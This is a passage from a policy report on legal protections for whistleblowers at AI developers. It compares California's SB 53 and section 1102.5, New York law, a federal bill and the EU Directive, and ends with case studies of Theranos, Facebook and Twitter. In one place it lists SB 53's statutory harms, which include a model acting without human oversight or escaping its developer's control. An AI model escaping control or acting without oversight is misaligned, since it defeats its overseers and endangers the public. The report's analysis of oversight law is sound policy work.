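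The employer may not punish an employee for reporting, for seeming likely to report, or for refusing to break the law. According to the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), these protections apply "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". They therefore cover duty speech, meaning concerns that people raise as part of their ordinary work. A safety tester's job is to report failures, and in some other states an employer could argue that a tester who did so was not blowing the whistle.

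An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for compensation. The employer also owes the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Smith, in *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, describes changes that have made these cases easier to bring. Employees who win have been able to recover their legal fees since 2021, and the state's Supreme Court settled the burden of proof in employees' favour in 2022. Since 2024, the law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of the report, though the employer can try to rebut the presumption.

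The burden of proof works in two steps. Suppose a company dismisses a tester three weeks after the tester files a report, and blames a reorganisation. The tester must first show that the report was probably one factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. A reorganisation plan written before the report that already listed the tester's post for removal would greatly help the company.

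But the law covers only reports of illegal conduct. LawAI imagines a company whose tests show that a model can, with a little manipulation, give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who warns the government.

Section 1102.5 also does not cover self-employed contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack models in search of weaknesses. A court might, however, treat a contractor who works full-time for one company as an employee. The section also treats some companies as the employer of the agency workers they use, so a tester supplied by a staffing agency may have protection that a freelance tester lacks.

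### How a broken promise became reportable

SB 53 left section 1102.5 in place but gave AI employees more violations to report. Suppose a company's safety framework promises that, before each new model is released, an outside team will test whether it can help someone make biological weapons. In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, an employee who discovered that the company had skipped this test would have had only a broken company policy to report, not a violation of law, unless the company had also illegally misled customers or investors.

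SB 53 made large developers' frameworks binding in January 2026, so developers who skip a test their framework requires now violate a state statute. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation, even if they don't work on safety. For example, an accountant who noticed that nobody had paid the outside testers could report it if that gave them reasonable cause to believe the test had not happened.

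SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is legal if it was reasonable at the time.

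According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees have legal protection for the first time when they correct their company's statements about frontier safety. The protection covers only corrections made to the authorities or to people inside the company, so the public may never hear them. SB 53 fines only large frontier developers for false statements, up to $1 million, though employees of smaller frontier developers have the same protection for reporting them.

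These rules cover only some claims. Falsely claiming that a chatbot is safe for teenagers does not violate SB 53, though it may violate the consumer protection laws that eight states are using against OpenAI. A company can also drop a promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. If a framework promises only "appropriate testing", employees will struggle to show that any particular test was required.

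### Warning about a lawful catastrophe

SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only if they come from covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It isn't clear who belongs to this group. LawAI notes that the definition of a critical safety incident in this part of the law includes the theft of a model's weights that causes a loss of property. The group could therefore include everyone who works on information security, though a narrower reading would limit it to the team that handles catastrophic risks.

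A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, to which the model contributes in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
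- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help therefore does not count, however much damage it does. A model that could kill hundreds of people, a few in each incident, does not count either.

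The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that legislators narrowed these protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote. Earlier drafts covered all employees, contractors and board members. Under SB 53's wording, a covered employee can report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, contrary to the newspaper's claim that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but the damage threshold is still hard to apply. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to predict the amount of damage, which overstates the difficulty.

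Suppose a researcher thinks a model will help somebody carry out a poisoning, with a 90% chance of killing 20 people and a 10% chance of killing 80. SB 53's definition concerns the risk of an incident with more than 50 casualties, which here is 10%. It does not matter that the expected toll is only 26 deaths (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80). The researcher could reasonably argue that 10% is a "material" risk, but SB 53 does not define the word, and few people would want to risk their job on that argument.

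Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. LawAI doubts that members of Congress count as a "federal authority". The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. It is also unclear what the attorney general could do about a danger that breaks no law, other than pass the report to legislators or other agencies.

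Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must tell its officers and directors about reports and its responses, except for any officer or director the report accuses. This makes it harder for a middle manager to hide a complaint from senior leadership. But SB 53 does not stop the company from trying to identify the author, which is easy if only five people saw the test result in question. A good-faith belief is enough to use the channel, but if the company identifies and punishes the employee, they are protected only if they had "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is a stricter standard.

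Retaliation cases use the same two-step burden of proof as section 1102.5. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating before the trial, and can keep that order in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue it, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. Cases often take years, so an early order could help a dismissed researcher more than the final judgment.

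SB 53 left the penalty for retaliation at $10,000, which LawAI calls meagre beside the $1 million penalty for other violations. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, so $10,000 is less than a week's pay. Compensation would cost the company more, since an engineer on that salary who spent two years out of work would lose over $1.1 million in pay alone. A company might still accept that cost to avoid delaying a major product.

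### Does the threshold apply to the company or the model?

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

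SB 53 can still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that "most" is consistent with the larger Mythos and Fable models having used more. Anthropic also published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered.

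But many of SB 53's rules apply to individual models. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, the reports that accompany a release, and mandatory incident reporting apply to frontier models, each trained with more than 10^26 operations. The protection for covered employees applies to a frontier developer's "foundation models", which are general-purpose models of any size.

Suppose a frontier developer trains a smaller model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold. The company's tests show that the model can help make a biological weapon, but the company publicly denies it. A covered employee may still warn the attorney general about the danger. An engineer on another team would have to rely on some other law, such as a ban on deceiving consumers, because a false statement about a model below the threshold does not violate SB 53. If the company had never started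 training a model above the threshold, SB 53 would not protect the covered employee either.

Companies usually keep secret how much computing power they use, so an employee may not know whether SB 53 applies. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Section 1102.5 still protects an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes that a model is above the computing threshold. But SB 53 protects a researcher who warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law only if the employer is in fact a frontier developer.

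Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

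California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The legislature could instead define a frontier model by what it can do. That would cover capable models trained with less computing power, but companies run most of the capability tests, so they would largely decide whether the law applied to them. A computing threshold is cruder, but an auditor can check it against records.

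### New York's law and the RAISE Act

New York already protects employees who report a danger, even if the employer is not breaking the law. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers an employee who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the law or that its activities pose "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law does not specify how the harm must occur or set a minimum number of victims, and LawAI notes that a danger to even one person can qualify.

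Section 740 also covers former employees and individual contractors, and it applies whether or not the report was part of the person's job. Before going to a public body, the worker usually has to raise the matter with a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct it. The worker can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if the worker reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence. California does not require workers to warn their employer first. Such a warning gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but also time to prepare a case for dismissing the worker.

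New York workers who suffer retaliation have two years to sue for reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees. The civil penalty is again up to $10,000, but a jury can add punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. Punitive damages threaten a company with billions in revenue more than the penalty does.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing law to protect AI workers, so it has no special category of covered employee. Workers will be able to report a breach of the RAISE Act's duties under section 740, because the breach will be a violation of law.

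In September 2026 New York's attorney general asked AI workers to bring information to the attorney general's office. The appeal gave workers no new rights. Because the office is a public body under section 740, workers who report to it are protected if they have first told a supervisor or meet one of the exceptions. However, section 740 mainly helps people who work in New York, and most frontier AI staff work in California.

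### The federal bill

A federal law would remove most of these differences between states. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a matching bill in the House.

The bill would cover employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress.

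A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department did not decide the case within 180 days, the worker could ask a federal court for a jury trial. Remedies would include reinstatement and twice the lost pay. Companies could not use an employment contract to waive these rights or to force the dispute into private arbitration.

These terms are broader than SB 53's in almost every respect, but the federal bill has not become law. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

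Federal legislation could also weaken state protections. In 2026 Anthropic sent some congressional offices a draft AI safety bill that would override certain state rules. But Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft would leave whistleblower laws to the states (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Leaving whistleblower laws alone might not be enough if Congress cancelled the duty to follow a safety framework. Section 1102.5 protects reports of illegal conduct, and employees could no longer report a breach of a framework as a violation of SB 53. A new federal duty to follow frameworks would solve this, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law.

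### The European Union's Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It applies to employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report.

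A person making a report needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They may go public if the authority fails to take appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. If a company then harms someone who made a report, it must prove it had a legitimate reason. Each country sets its own penalties and compensation, so a worker in Ireland may recover a different amount from one in France.

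Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. Ganz and Koch note that whoever receives a report has seven days to acknowledge it and normally three months to explain what they have done about it. An authority can take up to six months in justified cases. These deadlines give workers a date after which they can take the matter further. Because a directive binds the member states, the deadlines apply to companies and national authorities but not directly to the European AI Office.

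The Office launched its anonymous whistleblower tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the Directive covered AI Act breaches. Users can send encrypted reports and documents, then answer the Office's questions without giving their names. Unlike the EU's public complaints form, the tool accepts reports about frontier developers' duties. The Directive still protects anonymous reporters if their company later identifies them.

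The Directive is less helpful to a researcher who reports a danger that breaks no rule. The researcher would have to argue that the company had failed in its AI Act duty to assess and reduce serious risks. That argument could often succeed, because the duty is broad. Reporting a broken promise raises a similar problem, since a developer can abandon part of its own framework without necessarily violating the Act.

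Staff outside the EU can use the Office's tool, but European law gives them little protection if their employer finds out. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tells the Office that their company understated a model's risks, and the company fires them. Section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of American law, and it is unclear whether a European regulator counts as a "government agency" under that section. SB 53 does not list European regulators among the recipients for reports of catastrophic risks. The engineer would have a stronger claim to protection if they gave the same facts to California's attorney general and those facts also showed a breach of SB 53.

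Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety if they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. The conditions are stricter for reports to people outside the company. Like New York's law, British law sets no minimum number of victims.

### Four people, two reports

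To see the differences, suppose a large frontier developer has broken a promise in its safety framework about its largest model. It has also discovered that one of its products, which is legal to sell, might kill 30 people in a single accident. Four people learn of both problems, have good evidence, and tell their state's attorney general. For New York, assume also that they have already told a supervisor and that the RAISE Act is in force.

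| Who reports | California: broken promise | California: lawful risk to 30 people | New York: either report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher employed by the developer | Protected | Not protected by these laws | Protected |
| Engineer on another team | Protected | Not protected by these laws | Protected |
| Self-employed contractor | Usually not protected | Not protected by these laws | Protected |
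| Employee of an outside evaluator | Protected only against the evaluator | Not protected by these laws | Usually not protected |

In California, neither the safety researcher nor the engineer would be protected. If the accident could kill 60 people in one of the ways SB 53 lists, only the researcher would be. A dismissed employee might also persuade a court that the dismissal violated a clear public policy, but LawAI warns that the outcome of such cases is hard to predict, even with a lawyer's help.

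Section 1102.5 also covers reports of violations by someone other than the employer, so an outside evaluation firm in California may not dismiss an employee for reporting the developer's breach. But it does not stop the developer from ending the firm's access, and METR's experience shows that evaluators have most reason to fear losing access.

California's new law on AI auditors, AB 1405, does not close this gap. According to a digest on CalMatters' website, it prohibits registered auditors from punishing their own staff for certain whistleblowing, which a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes as reports that the auditor itself has broken the rules. The law would therefore protect a junior auditor who reported that a boss had taken a bribe, but not an audit firm that reported the company that hired it.

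In the EU, all four could have protection if the broken promise also breached the AI Act. The Directive protects suppliers' staff and the organisations that whistleblowers work for, and it treats the early cancellation of a supplier's contract as retaliation. An evaluation firm in Paris could therefore challenge a developer that cancelled its contract in retaliation, which a firm in San Francisco could not do under section 1102.5 or SB 53.

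### Trade secrets and unfounded reports

AI companies have two main objections to broader protection. The first is that it would expose their trade secrets. LawAI takes this seriously, because a law that protected every disclosure about frontier models would let a company steal a competitor's methods by hiring one of its engineers. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it.

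Both dangers come mainly from telling the public or a competitor, so they are much smaller if the law protects only confidential reports to a government office that can store secrets safely. SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and the attorney general must give strong weight to trade secrets before passing a report on. Reports can still leak from a government office, but a whistleblower seldom needs to hand over model weights or training code to show that a company skipped a test.

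Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and almost everything about a frontier model could count as one. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reveals secrets to warn about a danger that breaks no law may therefore lack this immunity, even where SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate.

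Companies often make staff sign broad confidentiality agreements. LawAI criticised an early draft of SB 53 because it prohibited rules and policies that prevent reporting but did not mention contracts. The final law also prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting. Other employees do not have this explicit protection. A court might refuse to enforce a secrecy agreement against them, but many would stay quiet rather than find out.

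The second objection is that broader protection would encourage unfounded reports. Sunny Gandhi, of the advocacy group Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if the protections covered too many people, many more might use them unfairly. An engineer on another team may misunderstand a test result. An employee who expects to lose their job might make a report hoping to become harder to fire, and under California's 90-day presumption that could sometimes work.

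The laws contain safeguards against misuse. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe what they report, and an employer can still dismiss someone for poor work if it can prove that this was the reason. EU countries must penalise people who knowingly report false information. In New York, a court can order a worker whose lawsuit has no basis in law or fact to pay the employer's legal costs. A mistaken report to a regulator takes up some of the company's and the regulator's time, but does not by itself lead to a penalty.

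Narrow rules can also make reports less accurate. A researcher who would be protected for warning about 51 deaths but not 30 has a reason to exaggerate the risk. And if the law protects only the safety team for reporting dangers that break no law, a company can reduce the number of protected workers by assigning fewer people to safety. Safety staff usually understand the risks best, which is the better argument for protecting only them, but an investigator can take expertise into account after reading the report.

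### What AIWI wants legislators to change

Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reports of any substantial danger to public health, public safety or national security, however the harm might occur. They would cover contractors, board members, job applicants and the staff of outside evaluators, and would explicitly protect duty speech (reports people make as part of their jobs), as California and New York already do. AIWI exists to help whistleblowers, so it can be expected to favour broad rules, but the EU's Directive already covers most of the groups Ganz and Koch list.

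Among their recommendations on how AI companies pay and employ people, Ganz and Koch want the law to say explicitly that lost shares count as part of a whistleblower's losses. Courts may already treat them that way. According to figures they cite, shares make up 44–57% of pay for engineers at Anthropic, or about $245,000 to $317,000 a year for an engineer who earns $557,000. An explicit rule would let engineers decide whether to report something without having to guess how a judge would treat that loss.

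They also want to let foreign workers stay in the United States while they pursue a retaliation claim. A worker on a common type of skilled-worker visa usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave, and lawsuits take far longer. California and New York cannot fix this themselves, because the federal government controls immigration.

Ganz and Koch would set fines for retaliation as a share of revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a 0.1% fine would be $5 million, 500 times California's current maximum for a single violation. They would also make individual managers criminally liable. That would be a stronger deterrent, but it could make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever complained, even someone who did their job badly.

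They do not recommend protecting disclosures to the public, which they consider unprecedented in the United States, although they note that international best practice protects them when the danger is grave or urgent. This is a cautious choice for an organisation that represents whistleblowers, and it makes it more important that government offices can respond to warnings. If an attorney general ignores a warning, a worker in California or New York has no clearly protected way to take it to the press.

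Ganz and Koch therefore want every agency that receives these reports to have access to AI experts, deadlines for replying, and a duty to publish how many reports it gets and what happens to them. California has adopted part of this in SB 53, which requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports from January 2027 but sets no deadline for answering them.

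## Have whistleblower laws worked against technology firms?

The whistleblower laws written for AI are too new to have a track record, but American securities law has protected people who report corporate fraud since 2002 and has paid some of them since 2010. Several of these people worked at technology companies. Whether the law worked for them depends on whether success means stopping the harm, penalizing the company, or preserving the whistleblower's career and savings. One often happens without the others. A company may pay a fine and keep selling the same product, or a regulator may close a laboratory while the former employee who reported it is still paying lawyers.

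### Protection, rewards and misled investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the oversight board for company auditors, bars publicly traded companies and their contractors from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The employee must reasonably believe that someone has committed mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or has broken a federal law against defrauding shareholders or a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

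An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. As in the federal AI bill, they can go to court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide. They must show that their report contributed to their dismissal or other punishment. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they need not prove the company meant to retaliate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person who voluntarily provides original information can receive 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects, if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The agency may pay less to people who waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. One person saved SEC staff a lot of time on a complicated case but received nothing because the agency had not collected any money.

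Dodd-Frank also lets victims of retaliation recover twice their lost pay. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, this has applied only to people who reported to the SEC. An employee who told only a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

Both laws exist to protect investors, so they don't fit public safety concerns well. As with California's section 1102.5, reporting a danger is not enough by itself to qualify for protection. A tester who finds that a listed company's AI model can help people make weapons needs a reasonable belief that, for example, the company has misled shareholders about it. A false statement usually counts as securities fraud only if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. Sarbanes-Oxley also leaves out most privately owned companies, so Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public affects whether the law covers its staff.

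A reasonable belief may not be enough to protect a whistleblower. *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (Berkman, 2026) describes an executive at a listed technology company who objected to plans to advertise a product as working in "real time" and later lost his job. The judge accepted that he reasonably believed shareholders could be misled, but ruled against him because he had not shown that his employer knew he was blowing the whistle. A safety tester who criticises products every week could have the same problem, since managers may mistake a serious warning for routine work.

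### What the rewards and protections have produced

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275, so about 15% of the people whose claims it decided received one. The 15% figure is not the success rate for tips, because most people who send a tip never get as far as claiming an award, and a case can take years.

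SEC whistleblower awards have fallen sharply since 2023, according to figures in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026, to 10 August | $88 million | 25 (with published amounts) | $3.5 million |

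The headline of Wang's article is wrong about the average, which rose in 2026. But three people received nearly 90% of that year's money, and 14 of the 25 recipients got less than $500,000 each. The fall since 2023 also looks steeper than it was, because a single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total.

The SEC may also be doing less with the tips it gets. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026), which represents whistleblowers, links a slowdown in enforcement to a 17% cut in the agency's staff during 2025. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 award claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. That record would discourage an employee deciding whether to risk a career on a report, even though later awards that year included one of $50 million.

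The record on protection is worse. The law professor Richard Moberly examined all of the Labor Department's decisions on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in the Act's first three years, more than 700. Although the Act appeared generous to whistleblowers, employees won only 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of appeals to the department's judges. Many lost on technical points, such as missing the deadline or working for a subsidiary that the Act did not clearly cover. Congress has since doubled the 90-day deadline and extended the Act to subsidiaries. Moberly's figures are about twenty years old, and he did not count settlements as wins, although a settlement may give an employee most of what they wanted.

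### Do whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud?

Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. These figures appear to come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, whose 2016 Report to the Nations gives 39.1% for tips and 16.5% for internal audits.

The association asked its members to describe the largest fraud each had recently investigated, and tallied how the frauds were first detected. The sample contained 2,410 cases of "occupational fraud", in which people abuse their jobs to enrich themselves, usually at their employer's expense. More than four-fifths involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, such as a bookkeeper paying invoices from a company that does not exist. Fewer than one in ten involved false financial statements, which are closer to false safety claims.

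"Tips" is also a wider category than "whistleblowers". Only about half of the tips came from employees, and many of the rest came from customers and suppliers. Employees' tips therefore accounted for about 20% of the cases (0.391 × 0.515), which is still more than internal audits.

A more relevant study, by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covered 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, mostly cases where the company had deceived outsiders. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This is some of the best evidence that rewards work, although health care differs from other industries in many ways.

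Insiders seem to find more fraud than the professionals whose job is to look for it, but neither study measured how often employees notice a dangerous product.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at what happened to whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit that supports them. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, the researchers spent up to three hours on interviews, news reports and other sources, and recorded 58 pieces of information.

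The rates are ranges where the sources were unclear. For example, 17 of the 30 people definitely suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the rate is 57–67%. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. At least four people received death threats.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. This fits a pattern of people turning to regulators or journalists after managers have ignored them. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive and 27% a financial one, and these were often the same people. Only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the case for large rewards is based more on experiments and the SEC's record than on this sample.

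The study also found that fear of retaliation helped discourage people from reporting in at least 13 cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report did so in at least 12. The sources lacked this information for about as many cases again, so it is unclear which was the greater deterrent. But a law that deals only with retaliation does not address the doubt that anyone will act on a report, which is also a large obstacle.

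Beri and Baker acknowledge the study's limits. Even if the lists were representative, sampling error with only 30 cases means the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 39% to 74%. The lists are also unrepresentative, since they include only people whose reports became famous and, by Beri and Baker's account, succeeded, so the sample cannot show why some reports fail.

### Theranos and the laboratory inspectors

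Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Patients and doctors used the results to decide on treatment. Two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw that the company's own device often gave unreliable results and that staff discarded readings that would have failed quality checks. Both raised this inside the company and left in the spring of 2014.

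Shultz had already written to New York's laboratory regulator under an assumed name. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that licenses medical laboratories. CMS inspectors visited Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, that month. In January 2016 the agency told the company that problems there posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health. Theranos withdrew two years of results from its device. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July, and the company closed its remaining laboratories that autumn.

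CMS had written accuracy standards, the right to enter the building and read the records, and the power to stop the testing, so Cheung did not have to persuade anyone that investors had lost money. CMS also had help from the press, since the *Wall Street Journal* was preparing its first article on Theranos when Cheung wrote to the agency.

Theranos denied the newspaper's allegations. The penalties that followed were mainly for deceiving investors. The SEC charged the company with fraud in March 2018, which shows that securities law can reach a privately owned firm. In 2022, juries convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani. Holmes's jury acquitted her of the charges that concerned patients. Holmes was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison and Balwani to nearly 13. An appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025.

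The law did little for Cheung and Shultz. They had already left Theranos, so they mainly feared being sued for breaking their confidentiality agreements. The company's lawyers sent Cheung a threatening letter and spent months pressing Shultz, whose grandfather, a former US secretary of state, sat on its board. Shultz said his parents paid more than $400,000 in legal fees, which few junior laboratory workers' families could afford.

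### Facebook: eight complaints and a $17 billion settlement

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook (now Meta) in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. With help from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit law firm, she gave them to the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*, according to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*.

Her main concern was harm to users, but she had to present it to the SEC as harm to investors. *SEC Complaints*, an analysis on the national security law website Just Security, covers all eight complaints. The one on children cites internal research in which 13% of teenage girls on Instagram said Instagram made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. According to the complaint, investors needed to know this because informed parents might keep their children off the platform, regulators might step in, and some shareholders would object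 on ethical grounds.

Another complaint shows how a safety claim can mislead even when its numbers are correct. Facebook boasted that it proactively found over 90% of the hate speech it identified. According to internal records, it removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 40, 38 of which its software found before anyone complained. The company can truthfully report a 95% rate of proactive detection while leaving 96% of the hate speech online. Someone who saw only the published figure could not have discovered how much remained.

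Facebook said the newspaper had mischaracterised its work, and the company's head of safety denied that the research showed Instagram caused self-harm. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said several of Haugen's claims made no sense.

The complaints have led to no publicly known SEC penalty. The SEC can choose whether to investigate and doesn't have to explain its choice, so outsiders can't tell whether it found the evidence weak, the link to investors unconvincing or other cases more urgent.

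The documents were more useful to shareholders, who sued Meta. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed part of the case, *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta* (2024). The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the judge left in place claims about Instagram's effect on young people and about whether Facebook applied its rules consistently. Haugen had raised both subjects with the SEC.

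State attorneys general achieved much more. They began investigating after the newspaper's 2021 reports, and 29 states sued Meta together in 2023. In August 2026, in the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). The states alleged that Meta broke consumer protection laws by hiding known risks, so they did not have to show that it deceived investors.

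Other insiders supplied key evidence. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta acknowledged, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports. Lawyers confronted the head of Instagram with an internal document showing that 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature the company had promoted as a safeguard. On the eve of the trial, Meta had asked the judge to bar a whistleblower from testifying, a request the judge called a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

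Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement needs the judge's approval. Its terms include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 unless a parent lifts it, and an independent auditor who can talk directly to the attorneys general. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* highlights a ban on false or misleading statements about safety features. If Meta breaks the ban, the states can enforce the order without proving a new violation of consumer law, a consequence that self-certified safety claims usually lack.

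The result came five years after Haugen's disclosures, and many of the teenagers in Facebook's research are now adults. Spread over ten years, the $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The states could demand documents themselves and might have sued without Haugen, but they would have had less reason to look and less idea of what to ask for.

Not every later judgment against Meta can be credited to Haugen. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for lies about data privacy, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports. The issues in that case included the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which another insider, Christopher Wylie, had helped to expose in 2018. The European Commission proposed the EU's Digital Services Act in December 2020, before Haugen left Facebook, although AIWI says her evidence contributed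 to the law.

Haugen fared fairly well. Facebook described the documents as stolen but never sued her, and she later published a memoir and founded a non-profit. Few employees with a grievance can expect a Senate hearing and a television interview that would make it embarrassing for the company to retaliate.

### Twitter: a security chief's warning

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020, after teenagers took over the accounts of several famous users. Twitter dismissed him in January 2022. That July he told the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department that about half of the company's staff had access to live systems and user data, that many servers ran outdated software, and that Twitter had misled its board and regulators. He also alleged that the company was breaking a 2011 agreement with the FTC to protect users' information.

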